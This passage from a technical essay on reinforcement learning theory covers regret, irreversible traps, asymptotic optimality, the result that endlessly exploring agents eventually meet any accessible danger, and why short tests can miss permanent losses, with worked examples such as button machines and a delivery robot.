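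Fruit and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that every problem with resets satisfies it. But the assumption also rules out starting in a harmless state like New, which the machine leaves for good at its first step. Fruit and colleagues left that case as an open problem. The later algorithms PMEVI-DT (by Boone and Zhang) and FOCUS cover it, since their guarantees hold in any weakly communicating MDP, but they don't cover traps either.

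Optimism is dangerous when these assumptions fail. Suppose a learner is running a machine with two settings. It knows that one earns 0.9 per step and has never tried the other. An optimistic algorithm assumes the untried setting will earn 1 per step forever, so the learner tries it. If doing so breaks the machine permanently, the learner loses 0.9 at every later step.

### Two machines with swapped buttons

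A less optimistic algorithm can't solve the problem in general. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a pair of environments, which we can describe as machines with two unmarked buttons, a and b. The learner has to press one at every step. On one machine, a earns 1 and b breaks the machine permanently, after which every step earns 0. On the other, the buttons' roles are reversed.

Let x be the probability that the learner presses a at the first step. The learner has no information yet, so x is the same for both machines. If b is the fatal button, the learner breaks the machine immediately with probability 1 − x and loses all T units of reward, so its expected regret is at least (1 − x)T. If a is the fatal button, its expected regret is at least xT. The two bounds add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

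Choosing the first button by coin toss gives an expected regret of exactly T/2 on both machines, because a learner that survives its first press knows which button to keep pressing. A learner that always starts with button a has no regret on the machine where a is safe and a regret of T on the machine where a is fatal. More computing power or a longer run would not help, because the learner can identify the fatal button only from the result of its first press, and by then it has either pressed the fatal button or already chosen the safe one.

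The result hardly changes if the bad button breaks the machine only once in 1,000 presses. Suppose that after t steps without a breakdown the learner has pressed a m times and b n times. Calculated before the first press, the probability of a breakdown by then is 1 − 0.999ⁿ on the machine where b is bad and 1 − 0.999ᵐ on the machine where a is bad. These probabilities add up to at least 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Over 10,000 steps, this gives a combined loss of about 9,000, so the learner loses at least 4,500 on one of the machines. A thousand presses without a breakdown are good evidence that a button is safe, but the learner can get that evidence only by risking a breakdown.

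Many proofs of sublinear regret avoid this conclusion by dividing time into episodes. Some assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. Others, as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* points out, treat what happened in earlier episodes as given, so a broken machine adds to the learner's regret only in the episode in which it broke. Algorithms designed for such guarantees tend to enter every trap they encounter. For example, if a learner presses a random button 1% of the time, it presses the fatal one with a probability of at least 0.5% per step, so the chance that the machine still works after 1,000 steps is below 1%.

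### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. Both choices are permanent, whereas pressing the right button on the machines changes nothing. They describe the learner as unable to neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, and unable to risk it, because it might lead to disaster.

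A learner can avoid an untried action only if it has another action available. Suppose it can wait, which it knows to be safe and which earns 0.5 per step, or take one untried action that leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. If it waits k steps before acting, it loses k/2 in the good case, where it should have acted at once, and (T − k)/2 in the bad case, where it should have kept waiting. These losses add up to T/2 for any k, so the larger is at least T/4. A known safe action therefore halves the unavoidable loss, but the loss is still proportional to T.

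Regret weights these two losses equally, but someone responsible for the system may not. The learner that waits forever has linear regret in the good case, but it has ruined nothing and can still act later. Waiting is the right choice for some applications, even though it fails the usual standard of learning.

A third version comes from work on robust MDPs, in which a policy has to do well in the worst of several possible environments. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use a starting state that earns nothing and two permanent end states that earn 1 and 0 per step. The two possible environments differ only in which action leads to which end state. In the worse one, regret per step approaches 1 − b, where b is the probability of the policy's less likely first action. Since b is at most 1/2, long-run regret is at least 1/2 per step.

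The example also shows how much reward an agent can lose by not knowing its environment when choices are permanent. An agent that knows which environment it is in can earn 1 per step in either, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 per step without that knowledge. Wang and Si prove that this gap disappears if all the possible environments are weakly communicating, because a single learning policy can then achieve the best gain in each of them.

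They attribute the failure to the learner visiting the starting state only once, which gives it no chance to learn there. This is right for their example, but the general cause is that a wrong choice lowers the best gain still available. On the machine whose bad button is fatal once in 1,000 presses, the learner revisits the Working state many times and still can't avoid the loss. A single visit can also be harmless, as with the New state, which every policy visits only once.

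### A slow recovery and a trap can cost the same

If a broken button-machine recovers with probability ε at each step, instead of staying broken as before, the learner that tosses a coin still breaks it with probability 1/2 but knows which button to avoid by the time the machine recovers. Its expected loss over T steps is about (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/(2ε). The argument about the first press still applies, so no learner can guarantee a smaller expected loss on both machines. The table shows this loss for three values of T.

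| Repair probability ε | Average recovery time | Loss over 10,000 steps | Loss over 1 million steps | Loss over 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 3,161 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million steps | 4,975 | 316,000 | 500,000 |
| 0 | Never recovers | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50 million |

The main distinction in regret theory is between the last two rows. If ε is 0.000001, the loss never exceeds 500,000, so the average loss per step goes to zero and learning succeeds by the usual standard. If ε is 0, the learner loses half a unit per step forever. Over 10,000 steps, however, the losses are 4,975 and 5,000, which differ by half a percent. Over any horizon much shorter than the recovery time, a slow recovery and a trap lead to nearly the same loss. When the horizon equals the recovery time, the loss is still 63% of the loss from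 a trap.

In a run of 10,000 steps, a mistake that takes much longer than that to recover from is effectively a trap. A proof that every mistake is reversible is therefore not enough without an upper limit on recovery time.

States that are slow to reach need different treatment, as with the queue. In the example of working and searching, suppose each search succeeds with probability 0.000001. Over 10,000 steps, constant searching earns about 50 in expectation and constant working earns 5,000, so a fully informed agent would always work. But its regret against the best gain of 1 would be 5,000. That regret comes from an unrealistic benchmark, because no policy could have earned 10,000 in that time. On the machine with the swapped buttons, the regret is a real loss, because an informed agent would have earned the full 10,000.

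### Why the multichain algorithms are not counterexamples

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe algorithms that find policies with optimal or near-optimal gain in multichain MDPs, which may contain traps. These results don't conflict with the impossibility proofs, because none of the algorithms has to collect good rewards in a single run that begins without knowledge of the environment. The papers make different assumptions about what the algorithm is given.

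Zurek and Chen (2025) developed fixed-point methods for computing a good policy in a multichain MDP when every transition probability and reward is known. A large part of this task is what they call navigation, which means steering toward the best of the regions that the process can't leave. They measure its difficulty by the gain-dropping time, the largest expected number of steps that any policy spends on actions that lower the best achievable gain. A policy's shortfall in gain is at most the time it spends on such actions times the largest expected drop per action, plus an error term for its performance within the regions.

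On the machine with a breakdown probability of 0.001 and no repair, "always fast" takes 1,000 gain-dropping actions on average, and each lowers the expected best gain by 0.001. The product is 1, which equals the gain the policy loses. A planner can calculate this without running the machine, but a learner has to press "fast" to find out that it is dangerous.

Yu and Heidt assume less, giving their algorithm the transition graph but no probabilities or rewards. It uses Q-learning methods to estimate the best gain in each region where the process could settle. It also learns whether to stay in each region or leave, and which exit to take. They prove that it almost surely reaches policies with the best gain after a finite time.

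For the machines with swapped buttons, the graph is enough because it shows which button leads to Broken. It would not be enough in Heaven or Hell if the learner didn't know which destination had the high reward. The algorithm would then need data from both destinations, which one run can't provide. Yu and Heidt allow data from a simulator or several runs, and they note that a single run may miss relevant parts of a multichain environment. They also suggest that a learner could discover the graph by exploring. That would work with a simulator or replaceable machines, but in a single run without resets, exploring would include pressing the fatal button.

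Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, study methods that adjust a policy in small steps in the direction that raises its gain. One version computes the steps exactly, and another estimates them using a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The objective averages over starting states, and every state has a positive probability of being the start.

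Lee and Ryu's guarantee compares the result only with policies that give every action a positive probability, a restriction that matters a great deal when there are traps. On the machine with a safe setting and no repair, each of these policies eventually breaks the machine by using "fast", so all of them have a gain of 0. A policy that breaks the machine immediately is therefore optimal by this standard, while the comparison excludes "always safe", which has a gain of 1. Lee and Ryu acknowledge that the best policy overall may do better than the best in this class. The restriction is nearly harmless in Heaven or Hell, because the agent chooses only once and can pick the right action with probability 0.999.

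With a simulator, a learner can tell the two button-machines apart with one trial press, without breaking anything real. This is why access to any state is such a strong assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* observes that most approaches with performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Accepting fatal mistakes is reasonable in a simulator, but only if it reproduces the dangers of the real system.

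### Assigning probabilities to the environments

A designer can settle for low regret on average instead of a guarantee in every environment. The Bayesian approach assigns each possible environment a probability, called the prior, and judges a learner by its regret averaged over the prior. If each of the two button-machines has probability 1/2, the average regret is at least T/2 for every learner. This prior is called unlearnable because no algorithm can make the average regret per step go to zero.

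A Bayes-optimal policy, meaning one that earns the most on average under the prior, still exists. It presses either button and, if the machine survives, keeps pressing the same one. This earns T/2 on average, and no policy can do better without more information. If the designer is 99% sure that a is the safe button, the Bayes-optimal policy presses a. Its average regret is then much lower, at 0.01 per step, but still doesn't shrink with time, because in 1% of cases the machine breaks at the first step. A Bayes-optimal policy therefore takes the best gamble available given the prior, but that gamble may still be bad.

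A Bayes-optimal policy may also never learn what an untried action does. In the example where waiting earns 0.5 per step and the untried action leads permanently to a reward of 1 or 0, the policy waits forever if the prior gives the good outcome a probability of 40%. It then earns on average 0.2 less per step than the best policy with the outcome known in advance. At 60%, it acts at once and receives 0 forever in 40% of cases, which gives the same average loss.

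Some priors that contain traps are learnable. If the machine had a gauge that showed which button was fatal, and reading it took one step, a learner could read it first and have a regret of 1, no matter how long the run was. Such a prior is learnable only if the learner can get enough information about the danger without exposing itself to it.

A prior can also rule out traps by giving them no probability. Fruit and colleagues noticed a related problem in regret bounds for posterior sampling, a method in which the learner repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. These bounds are proportional to the largest bias span of any environment the prior allows. Their example has two states, with rewards 0 and 1, and a single action that switches between them with probability θ, so the span is 1/(2θ). If the prior covers every θ above 0, the largest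 span is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. They expect the same of most continuous priors used in practice.

The average loss can be small even when the bound is infinite. Suppose the designer of the button-machines treats every repair probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average loss from a breakdown is then about ln T + 0.58 units over T steps. With an even chance of pressing the fatal button first, the expected loss is 4.9 over 10,000 steps and 7.2 over a million. These figures are low because very slow recoveries are very rare under this prior: a repair probability below 0.000001 has a one-in-a-million chance, and a true trap has none. If the designer instead reserves a 1% chance for a machine that never recovers, the expected loss rises to about 55 over 10,000 steps and about 5,000 over a million, with nearly all of the increase coming from that 1%.

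## What eventual optimality promises in unrestricted environments

The guarantees so far assume that the learner keeps returning to states it can recognise. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a conversation never returns to an earlier state, so a chatbot can't rely on this assumption. To cover such cases, theorists drop the list of states and define an environment as any rule that uses the whole history and the next action to give probabilities for the next observation and reward. The only restriction is that the environment must be computable, meaning that some program can calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) justify this restriction in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* by the hypothesis that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise.

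The two machines with swapped buttons are both computable, so no learner can have sublinear regret in every computable environment. The usual substitute is asymptotic optimality, which only requires the learner to eventually do as well as is still possible from the situation it has reached.

### Strong and weak optimality

The value of a policy at step t is the expected discounted reward from that step on, divided by the sum of the remaining discount weights. The division keeps values between 0 and 1. Without it, all values would shrink to zero over time and every policy would count as optimal in the end. The gap at step t is the best value obtainable after the history so far, minus the agent's own value. There are three main forms of asymptotic optimality, and each must hold in every environment of the class:

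- **Strong:** the gap goes to zero with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1.
- **In mean:** the expected gap goes to zero.

Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so the average gap goes to zero, as weak optimality requires. But at γ = 0.99 the gap is at least 0.01 at each of those steps, however late, so the agent fails the strong condition.

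An agent in a trap has no gap left, as with the broken machine in the first section, so it satisfies all three conditions in that environment. Cohen and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter had noted the same problem with a "hell" state that the agent chooses to enter. To them, the problem seemed unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some actions cannot be undone.

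### Which forms an agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter studied deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results and one positive one.

No deterministic policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. The proof starts with an environment where "up" always earns 0.5 and "down" earns 0. A strongly optimal agent may still play "down" occasionally, but after some step T it can't do so for a stretch that carries a quarter of its discount weight (29 steps at γ = 0.99), because each such stretch creates a gap of at least 0.125. A second environment is identical until the agent plays "down" for such a stretch after step T, and from then on "down" earns 1 per step. The agent never plays such a stretch, so it never discovers the higher reward. Its value stays at 0.5 or less, while always playing "down" is worth at least 0.75.

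No deterministic program can be even weakly optimal. For any such program, we can build an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action and rewards any other action. The program then earns 0 forever when it could have earned 1 per step.

The third negative result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for a far-sighted agent with discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)). With these weights, half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to t. To rule out a hidden reward, the agent would have to explore from step t to step 2t again and again, which would take up so much of its time that the average gap couldn't go to zero. If it stops exploring this way, there is an environment in which it misses a much better policy.

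A weakly optimal agent does exist under ordinary geometric discounting, where the weight at step t is γᵗ. It acts optimally for the first environment, in a list of all computable ones, that fits its history. At step k, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts log k steps. Each burst that covers the agent's horizon has a fixed chance of matching the optimal policy, which would expose any important error in the agent's current model. The share of time spent in bursts shrinks toward zero, and they take up roughly 100 of the first million steps if log is the natural logarithm. But at γ = 0.99, the horizon that covers 99% of the weight is 459 steps, and a single burst doesn't last that long until about step 10¹⁹⁹.

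In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) stresses that the negative results on strong optimality and far-sighted agents cover only deterministic policies. A randomised agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t. This probability goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often, including about 14 times in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues mention that a simple modification extends the computability result to randomised policies. For instance, the environment can reward whichever of two actions the agent is less likely to choose, so the agent earns no more than about half of what it could.

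Lattimore and Hutter did not think their computability result was fatal. They argued that the hostile environment is about as complex as the agent itself and that the world is generally not adversarial in this way, although an environment containing other learning agents might be. A computable agent may also be weakly optimal in a smaller but still very large class. They added that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour than behaviour in the limit. These are good reasons not to give up on learning agents, but the last is also a reason not to judge them by asymptotic optimality.

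### Three agents that explore forever

Later agents assign a probability to every computable environment and update it with each observation. Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling) draws one environment from these beliefs, acts as if it were the true one, and draws again after each effective horizon. BayesExp calculates how far it expects exploration to shift its probabilities. Whenever this expected shift exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it follows the most informative policy for a whole horizon. Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) considers "expeditions" of every length m and follows each with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)). It decides again at every step, so it rarely completes a long expedition. The chance of choosing the same ten-step expedition ten times in a row is at most about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

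| Agent | Form achieved | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak, in deterministic environments | Fixed (geometric discounting) |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |

Inq decides anew at every step, which is important for strong optimality. In an example from Leike, Thompson sampling starts a two-step detour to check for a hidden reward. After the first step, turning back would be better in the true environment, but the agent is committed for a full horizon. At γ = 0.99 this creates a gap of about 0.005 infinitely often. Inq will probably turn back, so its gap can go to zero even while it keeps exploring.

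None of the three agents is computable over the full class, and none has a guaranteed rate of convergence. Leike notes that in general environments, learning time cannot be bounded by a polynomial in the desired accuracy and confidence.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

An agent that never stops exploring will also keep exploring dangerous options. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* warns that such an agent must explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues later proved a theorem to this effect in their paper on curiosity.

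Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button a earns 0.9 per step. Button b earns nothing, and each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the machine for good. An agent that knew this would never press b.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it must not reach a point after which it always receives nearly the maximum reward for nearly all of its horizon. The machine satisfies the assumption because no policy there has a value above 0.9.

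The central step is the "try everything" lemma. If a situation recurs infinitely often and a program can recognise it, then for any computable plan and any number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often follow the plan for m consecutive steps from that situation.

To see why, suppose the agent presses b 20 times without breaking the machine and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 21st press of b, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, since a program only has to simulate the real machine and count the presses. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments. In the second one, pressing b is worth 1, but the agent's value stays at about 0.9 or less because the chance that it will ever press b again shrinks to zero. The agent isn't strongly optimal there, since the gap stays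 at about 0.1 or more.

The same argument applies to any other number of presses, so the agent can never stop. For plans of several steps, the proof is by induction. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, then each time it is one step from a possible heaven, and it can't decline that step forever.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and some computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, causes the event with at least a fixed probability ε. For a breakdown, the situation is "the machine works", the plan is "press b", and ε is 0.001. By the lemma, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The chance that the machine still works is 50% after 693 presses and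 1% after 4,603.

The full theorem is that, for any event, a strongly optimal agent in an environment without a heaven will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", in the authors' term.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it applies only if the dangerous situation makes up a positive share of all steps in the long run. If the machine exposes button b only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent can ignore it, unlike a strongly optimal one.

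### What "incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues chose the word because a person or an autopilot that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its ordinary freedom to act. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

The formal condition also covers milder cases. If the operator removes button b, a breakdown becomes inaccessible, but the agent still earns 0.9 per step. The condition covers dangers that fade, too. Suppose the nth press of b breaks the machine with probability 0.001/n². An agent can then press b forever and still have a 99.8% chance of never breaking the machine, because the risks add up to about 0.0016. The breakdown counts as inaccessible because, as the presses accumulate, the chance that a plan of any fixed length causes it shrinks toward zero. A more accurate description of the result would be "destroyed, or no longer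 exposed to a lasting risk of destruction".

The theorem also applies to good events. An agent that keeps trying everything will eventually make any discovery that remains accessible, unless it destroys itself first. The order of these events is crucial to someone deciding whether to run the agent, but the theorem doesn't determine it.

### How much the theorem settles

The theorem gives no time scale. Suppose an agent presses b with probability 1/t at step t. It will press b infinitely often, so the machine will certainly break. Yet the machine has a 98.6% chance of still working after a million steps, which doesn't fall to 50% until about step 10³⁰¹. An agent that instead presses b at every tenth step for its first 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of breaking the machine by then. Asymptotic optimality permits either schedule. Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of Thompson sampling,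 BayesExp and Inq in a small simulated grid with traps, and the agents explored until they fell into a trap. Destruction can therefore come early, but how early depends on the agent and the environment.

The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because it depends on there being room for improvement. If button a earned 1 per step, no environment could offer more, and the agent could leave b alone without losing anything. A designer might therefore try to give the maximum reward for ordinary good work. Cohen and colleagues say that an agent which recognised that it would receive such rewards forever could stop exploring, but that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when there is a heaven, so generous rewards would not protect these three agents, although they might protect one designed to stop exploring when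 it can't do better.

The premise that the agent must succeed in every computable environment is more vulnerable. Few engineers would take seriously the possibility that a button brings eternal reward on the 21st press after 20 presses brought nothing. If the agent may exclude such environments, and may also fail with a small probability, the danger can become small. Suppose the designer knows that b either never helps or has at least a 1/2 chance per press of leading to permanent maximum reward. An agent that gives up after seven fruitless presses misses a useful button less than 1% of the time, and its presses have only a 0.7% chance of breaking the machine.

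Both concessions are necessary. Suppose the agent may fail 1% of the time but must allow for every computable environment. For any number n, there is an environment in which the nth press brings the reward, so the agent must be at least 99% likely to reach n presses or break the machine first. The machine therefore breaks with at least 99% probability. If the agent instead excludes environments but must succeed with probability 1, it can't stop after seven presses or any other number, because a useful button may fail that many times in a row.

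Cohen and colleagues defend the broad class of environments because the real world isn't a fully observable process with finitely many states, and because they want results that hold for advanced agents. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great height would enable him to fly. He never tested it, and had to accept that he might be missing a huge opportunity. The story supports the paper's main conclusion, that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in dangerous environments, and shows that a sensible learner can decline to pursue it. No program can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the theorem is better read as evidence against this standard than as a prediction about any particular system.

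Cohen and colleagues also deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could simply mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Either condition might become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to incapacity. Both definitions may also be too broad, since an agent might have a copy running elsewhere when the original stops. The authors note that a formal definition exists in principle, such as the set of all histories after which a given person would say that the agent had been destroyed. This is enough for the proof, which works for any event. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system still has to show that destruction, as they define it, remains accessible with a fixed probability.

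### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent can eventually stop exploring. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers all computable environments and favours those with short programs. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal. As Lattimore and Hutter report, Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Orseau called this the "good enough effect", in which the agent no longer expects exploration to gain more reward than it gives up. If the environment changes after that, the agent doesn't notice. In Orseau's example, its value stays 0.5 below the best obtainable from then on.

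Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple agent that has a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It therefore assigns probability 1/4 to action 1 giving a reward of 1 from the start.

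Always choosing action 0 is worth 0.5. Trying action 1 once, at step 0, is worth more:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

If the trial succeeds, the agent earns 1 forever. If it fails, the agent loses one step's reward and returns to action 0. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores early.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, so the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial at any later step, if the agent has stayed with action 0 in the meantime, is worth at most

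102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. The agent stops exploring for good. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned, forever.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in view of their theorem. But the agent stops because trials cost more than it expects to gain, which is no guarantee of safety. If the first press of action 1 were fatal in reality, this agent could die at the start, because its prior contains no such danger. A bad prior can also do lasting harm, because an agent that doesn't explore never collects the evidence against it. Leike proves that for any prior over the computable environments there is another prior with which the Bayes-optimal agent performs almost as badly as possible, judged by the first. Whether stopping is wise therefore depends on how well the prior reflects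 the real dangers. (In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues propose another way out, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor.)

### When eventual optimality does imply low regret

If mistakes are recoverable, endless exploration is harmless in the long run. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter made this precise in their paper on Thompson sampling. They compare two agents at step t. One has followed the optimal discounted policy from the start, and the other has followed some other policy π, possibly the worst there is. If V* is the best value obtainable from an agent's current position, the environment is recoverable when

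maxπ | E[V* after the optimal policy] − E[V* after π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

In a recoverable environment, an agent's behavior before a late step t hardly affects its future, provided it acts optimally afterwards.

Their theorem combines this condition with three conditions on the discount function:

1. Every step has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent may behave arbitrarily badly at steps that don't count.
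2. The weights never increase. If they oscillated, the agent could shift its costly mistakes to steps with low weights.
3. The effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If it grew in proportion to time, the agent might spend a constant share of its life exploring.

If all this holds and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its regret is sublinear. Asymptotic optimality makes the agent's value approach the best value achievable from its current position, and recoverability makes that best value approach the value available to an agent that had behaved optimally from the start. The conditions on discounting then ensure that a small difference in discounted value implies a small difference in average reward.

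The converse is false. The agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, but its gap does not converge to zero.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. The machine from the first section is an example when it has a safe setting, a breakdown probability of 0.001 under "fast" and a repair probability of 0.009. At γ = 0.99, the best value is 1 from Working and about 0.47 from Broken. "Always fast" leaves the machine Broken 10% of the time, so its expected loss in best value stays at about 0.05 even at late steps. The environment therefore isn't recoverable in this sense, although a repair takes only 111 steps on average.

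The same machine is recoverable if the horizon grows. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* suggests the weights e^(−√t)/√t. The horizon that leaves out 1% of the weight is then about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step one million, while the average repair time is still 111 steps, so the loss from starting Broken becomes negligible. More generally, according to the paper, every finite weakly communicating environment is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit, even when the agent can't observe the full state.

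A fixed horizon can cause linear regret even without a trap. For example, the agent with γ = 0.9 never makes the ten-step move to a better place. The recoverability condition fails in this case because another policy would have left the agent in a much better position.

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so under these conditions its regret is sublinear. The proof limits regret after m steps to

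t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × H,

where H is the effective horizon at step m, and t₀ is the step after which the agent's discounted shortfall against any competing policy stays below ε. With ε = 0.01, H = 459 and t₀ = 10,000, regret after a million steps would be at most about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. But the theorem puts no upper limit on t₀, so nobody can calculate a waiting time from it as they can from UCRL2's bound.

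## Why good short-term feedback can hide an irreversible loss

Operators usually infer that a system will do well in the long run because it has scored well over many short periods. Few have a bound on how long it must run before its losses become acceptable.

If every mistake can be undone, the average reward over a period much longer than the span is a good guide to the gain, because the average over h steps is within span/h of the gain. A recoverable mistake reduces total reward by at most about the span, however long the system keeps running. The loss from a permanent mistake grows with the time that remains, but a short test may not show the difference. If a machine that produces a reward of 1 per step breaks down ten steps before the end of a test, the test shows a loss of 10, whether or not anyone can repair the machine afterwards. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving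 car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

### The delivery robot

A test can also end before anything goes wrong. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% risk that a passer-by will permanently wreck the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. A direct trip therefore earns 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points on average, compared with 80 for a safe trip.

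In a test of ten direct trips, the robot survives with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. About nine in ten such tests therefore show 900 points in 100 steps and no sign of danger. Five safe trips in the same time earn 400 points.

For longer runs, the expected total has a simple formula. The robot completes its nth direct trip with probability 0.99ⁿ, so n direct trips earn on average

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

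This never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the run. The safe route earns 4 points per step indefinitely.

| Steps | Direct route, expected total | Safe route, total | Chance that the robot survives the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 852 | 400 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5,649 | 4,000 | 37% |
| 1,880 | 7,563 | 7,520 | 15% |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 8,910 | 40,000 | 0.004% |

The safe route has the higher expected total only after about 1,900 steps. At 1,000 steps, the direct route still has the higher average, even though nearly two thirds of the robots on it have been lost. Testing many robots at once does not make the losses show up in the average. If 100 robots make ten direct trips each, about ten will be lost, but the group's average of 852 points is still more than twice the safe route's 400. The tester has to count the lost robots separately, because the score hardly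 reflects them.

These totals are for robots that never switch routes. A robot that knew when its run would end should take the safe route until about 810 steps remained, then switch to the direct route because it would have less to lose.

An agent that discounts may choose the direct route even if it knows the 1% risk exactly. If the robot receives its points on delivery, the values D of always taking the direct route and S of always taking the safe one satisfy

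D = 0.99γ¹⁰(90 + D) and S = γ²⁰(80 + S).

At γ = 0.99, D is about 770 and S about 359. The two are equal when 9.9x² + 80x − 89.1 = 0, where x = γ¹⁰. This gives x ≈ 0.992 and γ ≈ 0.9992, so the agent prefers the safe route only if its effective horizon exceeds about 1,240 steps.

The direct route can be the better choice when losses are reversible. If the operator receives a free replacement 500 steps after each loss, a direct trip takes 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 15 steps on average, including the waiting time. The route then earns 89.1/15 ≈ 5.9 points per step, compared with 4 for the safe route, and it remains better as long as replacements take less than about 1,230 steps. Ten successful test trips look the same whether a replacement would take 500 steps or never come, so the operator has to find out in some other way whether and when one would arrive.

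### How much a clean record proves

If the robot survives n trips, the tester can rule out any per-trip failure rate p that would have made this very unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate the tester can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 clean trips, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% per trip. At that rate, the robot would have a 5% chance of surviving another 100.

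Now suppose the operator wants a 95% chance that the robot survives 1,000 trips in service. The failure rate must then be at most about 0.005% per trip, or 1 in 19,500. To show this with 95% confidence, the tester needs

1,000 × ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58,400

trips without a single loss. The test therefore has to be about 58 times as long as the deployment. For a 99% chance of survival, it has to be 298 times as long. If the tester loses one robot along the way, the 58,400 trips become about 92,500.

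Prior knowledge can reduce these numbers. Someone who starts out considering every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely should give the robot a chance of (n + 1)/(n + N + 1) of surviving N more trips after n clean ones. For the next 1,000 trips, that chance reaches 95% after about 19,000 clean trips and is only 9% after 100. A designer who understands why the robot is safe may need far fewer trips, but confidence in its safety then depends on the designer's understanding as well as the test.

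The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same on every trip, in the test and in service. If it is, the tester can divide the 58,400 trips among many robots and finish quickly. But if the battery catches fire after about 500 trips, testing 5,840 robots for ten trips each will never reveal the danger. And if a learning agent changes its route, its accident-free trips on the old route provide little evidence about the new one.

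### The average over many runs and the result of one

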